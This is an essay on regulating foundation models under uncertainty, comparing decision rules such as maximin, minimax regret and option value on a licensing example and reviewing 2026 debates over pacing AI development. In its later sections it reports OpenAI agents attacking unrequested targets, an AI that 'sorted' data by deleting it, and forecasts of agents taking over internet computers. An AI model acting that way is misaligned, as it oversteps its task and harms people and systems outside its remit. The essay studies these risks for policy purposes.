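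A useful check is whether weaker evidence could change the conclusion. In the licensing example it could, because the government should license the model now if testing would lower the risk by less than 1 in 500. But if someone counts so many future people in the possible loss that even an undetectable reduction in risk would justify waiting, the argument has become a Pascal's mugging, because no realistic finding about the model could change its conclusion. The same reasoning could also support licensing now, since the year's delay might just as easily raise the chance of extinction by an equally tiny amount, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

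## Decision rules for when no probability can be given

Every calculation so far has needed a probability, or at least a range narrow enough to settle the decision. Suppose the government in the licensing example has neither, because its experts cannot say whether a catastrophe is nearly impossible or nearly certain. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases of Knightian uncertainty.

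The simplest rule is to treat every outcome as equally likely. If the model is either hazardous or safe, each possibility gets a probability of one half. But splitting the safe outcome into nine kinds would lower the probability of a hazard to one in ten. No evidence favours either way of counting, so the probabilities are arbitrary.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle allows regulators to act against a possible harm before scientists have proved it. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and other large environmental problems, and now has more than 20 definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, picks out three, each stricter than the last.

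The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin. It covers any threat to health or the environment, leaves out costs, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The strictest form, which the president of Friends of the Earth put to a US Senate committee in 2002, blocks an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

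In the licensing example, the weak form means the government cannot dismiss the danger just because nobody has proved it. But it still has to work out whether a year of testing is cost-effective, which was the original question. The strictest form would block the model forever, because no number of successful trials can show that its failure rate is zero.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid precautions too. Releasing the model might kill 10 million people, but waiting will lead to 20,000 deaths, so a principle that forbids harmful choices forbids both. According to Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012), Sunstein thinks the principle often seems to give clear advice only because people neglect probabilities.

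### Maximin and minimax regret

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been.

To apply them, suppose the model is either hazardous, in which case releasing it now will cause the catastrophe, or safe. Suppose also that a year of testing always removes the hazard. The table shows the lives lost:

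| Choice | Model is hazardous | Model is safe | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 9,980,000 |
| Wait a year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Releasing the model would lead to 9.98 million more deaths than waiting if it is hazardous, while waiting would lead to 20,000 deaths that a release would have prevented if it is safe. Both rules therefore favour waiting.

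Maximin and minimax regret set different limits on how many deaths from delay the government should accept, and neither limit depends on how likely the hazard is. Under maximin, the government should wait as long as the delay causes fewer than 10 million deaths, so it would accept 9.9 million certain deaths to avoid the possibility of 10 million. Under minimax regret, it should stop waiting once the delay causes more than 5 million deaths.

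### How the list of outcomes decides the answer

Now add a third possibility, in which the model is safe and would help researchers stop a pandemic that otherwise kills 12 million people during the year of testing:

| Choice | Model is hazardous | Model is safe | Model is safe and stops a pandemic | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 9,980,000 |
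| Wait a year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 12,020,000 | 12,020,000 | 12,020,000 |

Both rules now favour release, but only because somebody added a column. The government has learned nothing about how likely the pandemic is or how dangerous the model is. If the pandemic would have killed 9 million people instead of 12 million, both rules would favour waiting again.

The two rules can favour different choices if testing can fail. Setting the pandemic aside, suppose the testers might miss the hazard, so that the government licenses a dangerous model a year late. Waiting could then lead to the same catastrophe as release plus 20,000 more deaths, for a total of 10,020,000, so maximin favours release. Minimax regret still favours waiting, because even if the tests fail, waiting leads to only 20,000 more deaths than release. Maximin can therefore give perverse results for a precaution that usually works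 but might not.

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option the rule selects. If the first table also included a plan to release the model with no restrictions, that plan would save 11 million lives if the model is safe and kill 30 million people if it is hazardous. The rule would reject the plan because its largest regret is 29.98 million. But including it would increase the regret of the other two options if the model is safe. The largest regret would rise to 11.02 million for waiting and 11 million for the ordinary release, so the rule would switch from waiting to the ordinary release.

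Both rules therefore give a lot of power to whoever draws up the table. A developer could add a pandemic the model prevents, and a campaigner could add human extinction. Before using either rule, the government would have to decide which outcomes are credible enough to list, and apply the same standard to disasters the model might cause and those it might prevent.

### Farber's weighted rule

Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes a rule that takes account of the best case as well as the worst. For each option, the decision-maker calculates:

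α × harm in the worst case + (1 − α) × harm in the best case

The number α measures pessimism on a scale from 0 to 1. When α is 1, only the worst case counts, as in maximin, and when it is 0, only the best case counts.

Farber's rule depends on the list of outcomes just as much as the other rules do. With the two outcomes in the first table, releasing the model scores 10,000,000 × α and waiting scores 20,000, so the government should wait if α is above 0.002. With the pandemic added, waiting scores 20,000 + 12,000,000 × α, which is worse than releasing, however pessimistic the government is.

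The threshold of 0.002 equals the break-even probability of 1 in 500 because, when there are only two outcomes, giving the worst one a weight of α is the same arithmetic as giving it a probability of α. Farber treats α as a measure of hope and fear, not likelihood. But he also quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who allows that a hunch about the probabilities may influence the weight, so the rule may not avoid probabilities as fully as it seems to.

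The rule's main advantage is that officials and the public can follow it. They need to decide only three things: the best outcome worth considering, the worst, and how pessimistic to be. Farber suggests that the White House could publish standard values of α so that agencies would not apply very different levels of caution.

He tries the rule on climate change, with a worst case in which the world economy collapses at a loss of $1,000 trillion and a best case in which warming brings a gain of $1 trillion. Even with α at 0.01, doing nothing costs about $9 trillion. (The worst-case estimate he cites is actually ten times as large, which would raise the cost to about $99 trillion.) He is less cautious about nanotechnology, which might produce new cancer treatments and clean water but also carries poorly understood health risks. He thinks the rule would justify safety research and limits on public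 exposure, but probably not a halt to development.

Foundation models have large possible benefits, as nanotechnology does, and a very bad worst case, as climate change does. Because these extremes are so far apart, the result depends mostly on α, the relative weight given to the best and worst cases, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

### Sunstein's narrower principles

Sunstein rejects strong general versions of the precautionary principle but has proposed narrower ones for the worst dangers. Under his catastrophic-harm principle, governments should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even when they cannot reliably estimate its probability. Under his irreversible-harm principle, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open when a harm would be permanent and they expect to learn more.

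Sunstein has since defended maximin against a common objection from economists, who say that it makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Such people would give up any benefit to avoid the slightest danger. He replies that when the probability is truly unknown, nobody can call the danger slight. But he thinks this situation is rare in regulation, and that officials can more often put the chance of a catastrophe within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent.

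Even when the probability is unknown, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a society that can easily bear a $10 million loss would be foolish to do so.

He warns that removing the worst case for AI could mean giving up enormous gains in income and health, perhaps even "miracles", and that precautions can create new risks. A society that followed maximin for every conceivable catastrophe might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left to prevent a severe disaster that was 90 per cent likely. He also points out that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look dated.

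He nevertheless concludes that strong protection is reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions. A year of testing is a way of learning more, so his argument supports testing a model before release more clearly than banning it.

### The case for maximin in AI regulation

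The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that regulators should apply maximin to AI, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He favors this rule because AI's future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson replies that governments already act on risks they cannot calculate precisely, such as pandemics and climate change.

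The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options have unacceptable outcomes and people care little about what they give up. Stephen Gardiner, who adapted these conditions to the precautionary principle, added that the threat must be realistic.

Tokson's own evidence makes it doubtful that the first condition holds. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or more. He also suggests estimating the chance by multiplying the probabilities that people build superhuman AI, that its goals conflict with theirs and that it then destroys them. If such estimates are good enough to use, a 10 per cent chance would justify strong precautions without maximin; otherwise, they cannot show that the risk is substantial. He could reasonably reply that they are good enough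 to rule out a negligible risk but too rough for an expected-loss calculation. But he would then have a wide range of probabilities rather than none.

The outcomes are clearly unacceptable, whether the catastrophe is extinction or the 10 million deaths in the licensing example.

Whether people would give up much depends on the precaution. Tokson supports SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later that month. People might give up little under such requirements compared with a ban lasting several years. The licensing example doesn't meet the condition as Rawls meant it, because people wouldn't consider 20,000 lives a small loss, even though the catastrophe would kill 500 times as many.

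Tokson supports the claim that the threat is realistic with examples of AI systems that pursued the wrong goal, including one that learned to sort data by deleting it, and with the many species that humans have driven to extinction. The AI examples show a real fault that could become dangerous in a more capable system. The history of extinctions shows only what might happen if people lost control to something far more capable than themselves, and is weak evidence about whether they will. The threat of the misuse catastrophe in the licensing example is easier to judge because analysts can examine the steps an attacker would have to take.

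A larger problem is that Tokson wants regulation that reduces the risk, while maximin compares only worst outcomes. Maximin therefore gives no reason to prefer a law that makes a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible. A regulator who recommends such a law has to consider probabilities. Tokson is right that uncertainty does not excuse doing nothing, but the better argument for modest safety rules is that they cost little and might prevent a great deal of harm.

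### The case for using numbers anyway

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that governments should use cost–benefit analysis even for extreme and uncertain risks. He objects to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. No policy removes the worst outcome of a pandemic, so maximin cannot help an official choose between policies. He also argues that maximin would reject a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term danger.

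Sunstein would answer that examples like the heart drug include a probability, so they are not cases of Knightian uncertainty. Phillips-Robins replies that such uncertainty makes no sense for people who have to act, because every choice is an implicit bet.

The *Dutch book* argument shows that a person whose bets break the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. Suppose an official sells one ticket for 30 cents that pays €1 if a model is hazardous, and another for 60 cents that pays €1 if it is safe. Someone who buys both pays 90 cents and is sure to receive €1, so the official loses 10 cents. To avoid this loss, the official must set prices that add up to €1.

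This shows that probabilities should be consistent, not that anyone knows the right ones. Prices of 30 and 70 cents would protect the official from a certain loss, but so would 1 and 99 cents, and the two pairs could lead to different licensing decisions. Sunstein makes a similar point about his two Labradors. An observer could infer probabilities from how they react to cars and strange noises, but that would not mean the dogs knew the real odds.

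Phillips-Robins proposed amending Circular A-4, the guide that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies for analysing regulations. Agencies would estimate the costs and benefits, but would also have to make a convincing case in words, especially when the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He reasons that the more extraordinary a policy's claimed benefits are, the more likely the estimate is to contain a mistake.

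The circular has changed twice since then. OMB's *Regulatory Matters* page lists a revised version from November 2023, which began to apply in March 2024. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* and *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) both report that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. The 2003 text suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but warns that delay also has costs.

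### Rules for each use

Some critics think that regulators often cannot even list the possible outcomes. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) argues that generative AI is too changeable, and the societies that use it too complex, for risk management to prevent every harm. She thinks some harm is inevitable as people learn about the technology. Instead of general rules for all AI, she favours rules for particular uses, together with insurance and other remedies for when something goes wrong.

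If Howell is right about the unknown outcomes, maximin and minimax regret are hard to apply, because nobody can fill in the table of outcomes that both rules require. Her approach works well for a clinical assistant that sometimes gives bad advice, because a health regulator can set rules for clinics and patients can claim compensation.

Insurance works badly for the catastrophe in the licensing example. Compensation cannot make up for 10 million deaths, and no insurer could pay for them. Insurers also need some idea of the likely losses to set a premium, so someone still has to estimate them. A rule for clinics would not stop someone outside them from using the same model to make a weapon. Rules for particular uses can therefore supplement a decision about general release but not replace it.

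### When to wait for evidence

Kaivanto combines the weak precautionary principle with a weak "innovation principle", under which regulators also count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. The regulator can make two mistakes, restricting something safe or permitting something harmful, and compares their expected costs:

cost ratio = (chance it is safe × cost of restricting it) / (chance it is harmful × cost of permitting it)

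The regulator should restrict the product without waiting for more evidence if the ratio is very low, and permit it if the ratio is very high. In the "wait-and-monitor" range between these, the regulator should decide based on the evidence.

In the licensing example, wrongly holding the model back loses 20,000 lives and wrongly releasing it loses 9.98 million, so the ratio is 1 when the chance of a hazard is 1 in 500. The width of the middle range around that point depends on how well the tests distinguish hazardous models from safe ones. Suppose a test's scores vary by chance but are on average one standard deviation higher for hazardous models. If the government ignores results with less than a 1 per cent chance, Kaivanto's equations put the middle range between about 1 in 8,400 and 1 in 30. The range shrinks to between about 1 in 810 and 1 in 310 if the averages differ by only a fifth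 of a standard deviation, and it disappears if the test is worthless.

Kaivanto uses this to explain why debates about AI become polarised. People who do not trust the science see no point in waiting for it, so they immediately demand either a ban or a release, depending on which mistake they fear more.

The method still requires the probability that the product is harmful, so it does not solve the problem of Knightian uncertainty. It also requires the costs of both mistakes. Kaivanto thinks regulators can learn these in "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials limited in time and scale. The UK's medicines regulator runs one for AI medical devices. But Kaivanto concludes the method does not suit foundation models themselves, because they have too many possible uses for anyone to list the costs.

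### When waiting keeps options open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kaivanto traces the idea to a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about developing wilderness. A government that leaves a valley wild can still dam it later, but flooding the valley destroys the wilderness permanently. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it has a reason to wait.

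To see how this works for the licence, suppose the model would save 20,000 lives a year for ten years and that a year of testing would show for certain whether it is hazardous. The government would then license a safe model and refuse a hazardous one:

| Choice | Lives lost if hazardous | Lives lost if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 200,000 | 20,000 |
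| Refuse for good | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Testing the model first is never worse than refusing it permanently, and it saves 180,000 more lives if the model is safe. The government can therefore rule out permanent refusal without knowing any probabilities.

Calculating the option value requires a probability. If the chance of a hazard is 1 per cent, releasing the model now leads to an expected loss of 100,000 lives, compared with 21,800 for testing first. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 78,200 lives, entirely because of what the government learns.

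Waiting keeps options open when a release is hard to undo, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. But delay can also cause permanent losses, such as deaths in a pandemic that the model could have stopped. And if a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the government loses the choice it was waiting to make.

Whether waiting for more evidence is cautious also depends on what the government delays. If it delays a licence, the model stays off the market while testers study it. If it delays writing any rules, waiting can be risky, because companies can release their models in the meantime, and hospitals, businesses and public services may come to depend on them.

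The government may not have to choose between full release and withholding the model entirely until testing is finished. In the pandemic example, it could let vaccine researchers use the model under supervision while testing continued. If that were enough to stop the pandemic, the delay would lead to 20,000 deaths in every column of the table, and both maximin and minimax regret would favour this option. This depends on the developer keeping the model secure, since a stolen copy could cause the catastrophe the testing was meant to prevent.

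## The arguments for and against giving rare catastrophes priority

A decision rule can settle whether to grant a single licence, but a government also has to divide its money, staff and legislative time between addressing rare catastrophes and addressing the harms AI already causes. Giving catastrophes priority means dealing with them first when there aren't enough resources for both, and giving up some present benefits to prevent them.

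### The case for priority

The argument has four premises:

- The harm may be irreversible.
- Its probability is not negligible.
- Preparation takes years, so it has to start before the danger is clear.
- Developers would bear only part of the loss, so they spend too little on safety.

Irreversibility matters because people normally learn from disasters. After a deadly fire, survivors can change the building codes, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that led to extinction. This reasoning is much weaker for the catastrophe in the licensing example, which humanity would survive. The deaths of its 10 million victims would be no more irreversible than those of the 20,000 patients who die during a year's delay.

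Even a probability as low as 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI this century, implies about 30 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, though the estimate is unreliable. A harder problem for giving such risks priority is that nobody has measured how much spending would reduce them. A ministry that knows how to stop software from wrongly rejecting benefit claims may do more good by spending its money on that.

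In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, which supports the case for preparing early. But preparation can come too early to be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection does not apply to preparations that are useful whatever the models look like, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

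Developers would pay for only a small part of the damage from a very large disaster. American agencies value preventing a death at $10 million, so 10 million deaths would be a loss of $100 trillion. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could adopt a safeguard that costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of such a disaster by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard is worth $100 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the developer, which can lose no more than it owns. For this kind of reason, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), considers legal liability vital but insufficient.

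Amodei thinks competition can supply some of the missing incentive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. This can work only for practices that outsiders can see. Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race for capability.

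The best-supported of these premises is that a company would lose less from a disaster than society would, because a company can lose only what it can afford to pay, however likely the disaster is. This justifies safety requirements, but not necessarily giving catastrophes priority over everything else.

### The case against priority

Critics give five main reasons:

- Talk of catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms.
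- People in poverty lose certain gains.
- Warnings serve the companies that issue them.
- Strict rules entrench large companies.
- General resilience protects against more threats.

### The distraction claim

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to that editorial, also cites a Washington Post article published a week after the editorial, in which critics complained that people worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

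Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

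Reading headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. Throughout the June experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

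The May experiment gave the best evidence of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (p = 0.051). In June, with more participants, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Based on the published June figures, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

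These experiments cannot show what happens to budgets or legislative time. A committee with time for one AI bill this session has to choose between deepfakes and biological weapons, even if every voter worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured people's answers after they had read five headlines, whereas officials and journalists have followed the subject for years.

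To test whether interest in extinction has led institutions to neglect present harms, researchers would need to count grants, regulators' staff and hours of hearings before and after that interest rose. They would also need to find out whether the new money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Until someone does this, the claim remains unproven, though the survey results do not rule it out.

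Campaigners against catastrophic risks may also have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, report that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They find that concern rises when people hear about nearer dangers, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

### Catastrophe from accumulating harms

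The two agendas overlap if present harms can build up to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggested ways that existing systems could add to other existential risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) by distinguishing *decisive* from *accumulative* catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden collapse caused by one extremely capable AI system. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived destroys it.

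Her example takes place in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and there may be no recovery.

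Smaller harms could combine to make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose a city can survive a long blackout with just its reserve power, its emergency broadcasts or its volunteer network. If each fails independently 10 per cent of the time, all three fail in one blackout out of 1,000. If years of neglect and distrust raise each failure rate to 30 per cent, all three fail in 27 out of 1,000. Tripling each failure rate therefore makes the city 27 times as likely to be left without help.

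Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic to show how quickly a local crisis can spread. Her reply shows that damage could reach every region, but not that recovery would be impossible. Connections also let less damaged regions send help. Her argument is therefore more convincing for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and she allows for this weaker reading.

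She also answers critics who say nobody could track so many interacting harms. She argues that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, so regulators would not yet know which measurements should alarm them. She calls for simulations to test the idea.

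If Kasirzadeh is right, some spending on present harms, such as securing power grids against today's criminals, also helps to prevent catastrophes. She acknowledges that other present harms have little connection to catastrophe, and a government should still correct a biased hiring tool because it is unfair. Governments would also still have to make some choices between the agendas, since protecting voters from fakes would do little to stop a small group from making a pathogen.

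### Fairness between countries

The people who lose most from a delay may not be those who gain most from the safety it buys. Suppose that 15,000 of the 20,000 lives in the licensing example are in the poorest countries, home to a billion people, and that a catastrophe would kill the same share of people everywhere:

| | Poorest billion | Other 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost through a year's delay | 15,000 | 5,000 |
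| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1.25 million | 8.75 million |
| Break-even reduction in probability | 1 in 83 | 1 in 1,750 |

If testing lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, far more than would be lost because of the delay. But only 6,250 of the lives saved would be among the billion people in the poorest countries, where the delay would cause 15,000 deaths.

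A pathogen would probably kill a larger share of people in poor countries, because they have fewer doctors and hospitals. If the death rate there were three times as high as elsewhere, 3 million of the victims would live in those countries. Their break-even point would then be exactly 1 in 200, so the delay would save as many of their lives as it took. People in poor countries therefore have reason to want both quick access and strong safeguards.

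The real gains from foundation models are also less certain than the 20,000 lives in the invented example. They can't yet be called "certain gains" in the way a treatment's proven benefits can.

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have little influence over safeguards or the pace of development. Amodei's proposals give the leading roles to AI companies, democratic governments and China. The UN General Assembly gives every member a vote, but the scientific panel it created is not allowed to recommend policies.

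A government that delays a model could fund health programmes to make up for the lives lost to the delay. If these programmes could save a life for $5,000, saving 15,000 lives would cost $75 million. They would save different people from those the model would have saved, so the moral problem would remain, but this would be much fairer than leaving the poorest patients to bear most of the harm from a delay meant to protect everyone.

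### Company interests and market power

An article in The Wire Science suggests that one possible reason the companies that build AI lead the warnings about extinction is that discussing a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice than dealing with harms their products already cause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that Amodei published his second essay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares.

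A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. The interests also conflict, because a warning can make a product seem powerful, but announcing a delay so soon after a listing could worry investors. Governments should give company warnings little weight on their own and rely more on tests and forecasts by people who do not profit from them.

Strict rules can favour large companies because many compliance costs are the same for everyone. If audits and legal advice cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 40 per cent for one earning $50 million. Governments can exempt small developers, but a growing challenger would then have to meet the rules just as it began to compete with the largest companies.

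Cooperation between developers carries a similar danger. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei suggests that governments may need to grant limited exemptions from antitrust law so that companies can work together on safety. Competitors allowed to discuss how quickly to improve their products could also use those discussions to keep prices high or newcomers out. The danger would be smaller if a public authority set the limits, although large companies could still lobby it.

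### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from a shock whatever its cause. They expect AI to change society much as earlier technologies did, and say that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides that the World Bank published under the same title, Narayanan expects the main effects to unfold over decades and says that preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track".

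Resilience can save more lives than a safeguard on one model because it works against many threats at once. If a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. In the invented pathogen scenario, misuse adds 5,000 expected deaths a year, 4,000 of them due to the new model. Better hospitals and faster vaccines that prevented a tenth of these deaths would save 10,500 people a year, while a perfect safeguard on the model would save 4,000.

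The comparison changes if the model's risk is ten times as high, or if the safeguard is much cheaper. Resilience cannot help after extinction, and a society may not recover from losing control of its institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay describes what they see as the median outcome. The median outcome is a reasonable basis for planning schools or hospitals, but the case for catastrophe policy comes from much worse outcomes.

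*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show AI will remain like earlier technologies. The essay still accepts that the policies proposed by those who treat AI as normal may be right, because slowing down defences while adversaries improve their attacks would be dangerous. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that the argument for treating AI as normal does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

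A government can support resilience without deciding whether AI is a normal technology, because most such measures have other benefits. It still has to judge whether resilience would be enough, and it probably wouldn't be for a disaster that spreads faster than people can respond.

### Restraint and competition

Even people who want to prevent catastrophes may think one company or country can achieve little alone. If a careful developer stops, its rivals continue, and the most capable models may then come from companies that take fewer precautions.

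Anthropic's own policy shows the force of this argument. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company itself would make that judgement.

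The argument is problematic because every developer can use it. Each may want all of them to slow down, but keep going because the others might not slow down. A shared rule can change this. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders think common safety standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Companies would also need proof that their rivals were complying, which is one reason Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees.

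Competition also weakens the case for delay less than it seems to. In the licensing example, suppose that testing would lower the risk by 1 in 200, saving 50,000 lives in expectation, while the delay would lose 20,000. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will immediately release a model that is equally dangerous and equally useful to clinics, the expected safety gain falls to 10,000 lives. The expected loss from waiting also falls, to 4,000, because patients could use the rival's model. Waiting saves fewer lives on balance than it would without the rival, but it is still the better choice. Competition would reverse the decision only if it brought some further loss, such as a more reckless developer taking the lead.

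Much of the debate about that further loss concerns China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from published models, proven methods and sometimes stolen secrets. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The article predicts that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

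These estimates support a delay of months better than one of several years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and that the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In the second half of 2026, these arguments became a dispute over *pacing*, or slowing improvements in AI enough for safety work to keep up. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test the most capable models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down. He noted, however, that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, although the White House was planning to vet models before wide release.

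Amodei called for pacing in September because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which sped up progress. He was also responding to an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and the July incident did little economic harm. He did not propose to stop training, but thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

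Some supporters of rapid progress also favored pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summed up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei's plan gives some grounds for this suspicion, because it seeks Chinese cooperation on safety while keeping American export controls.

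On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let regulators block models without adequate safeguards. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 employees to alignment and security.

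OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which society could relax as safety improved. The company said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

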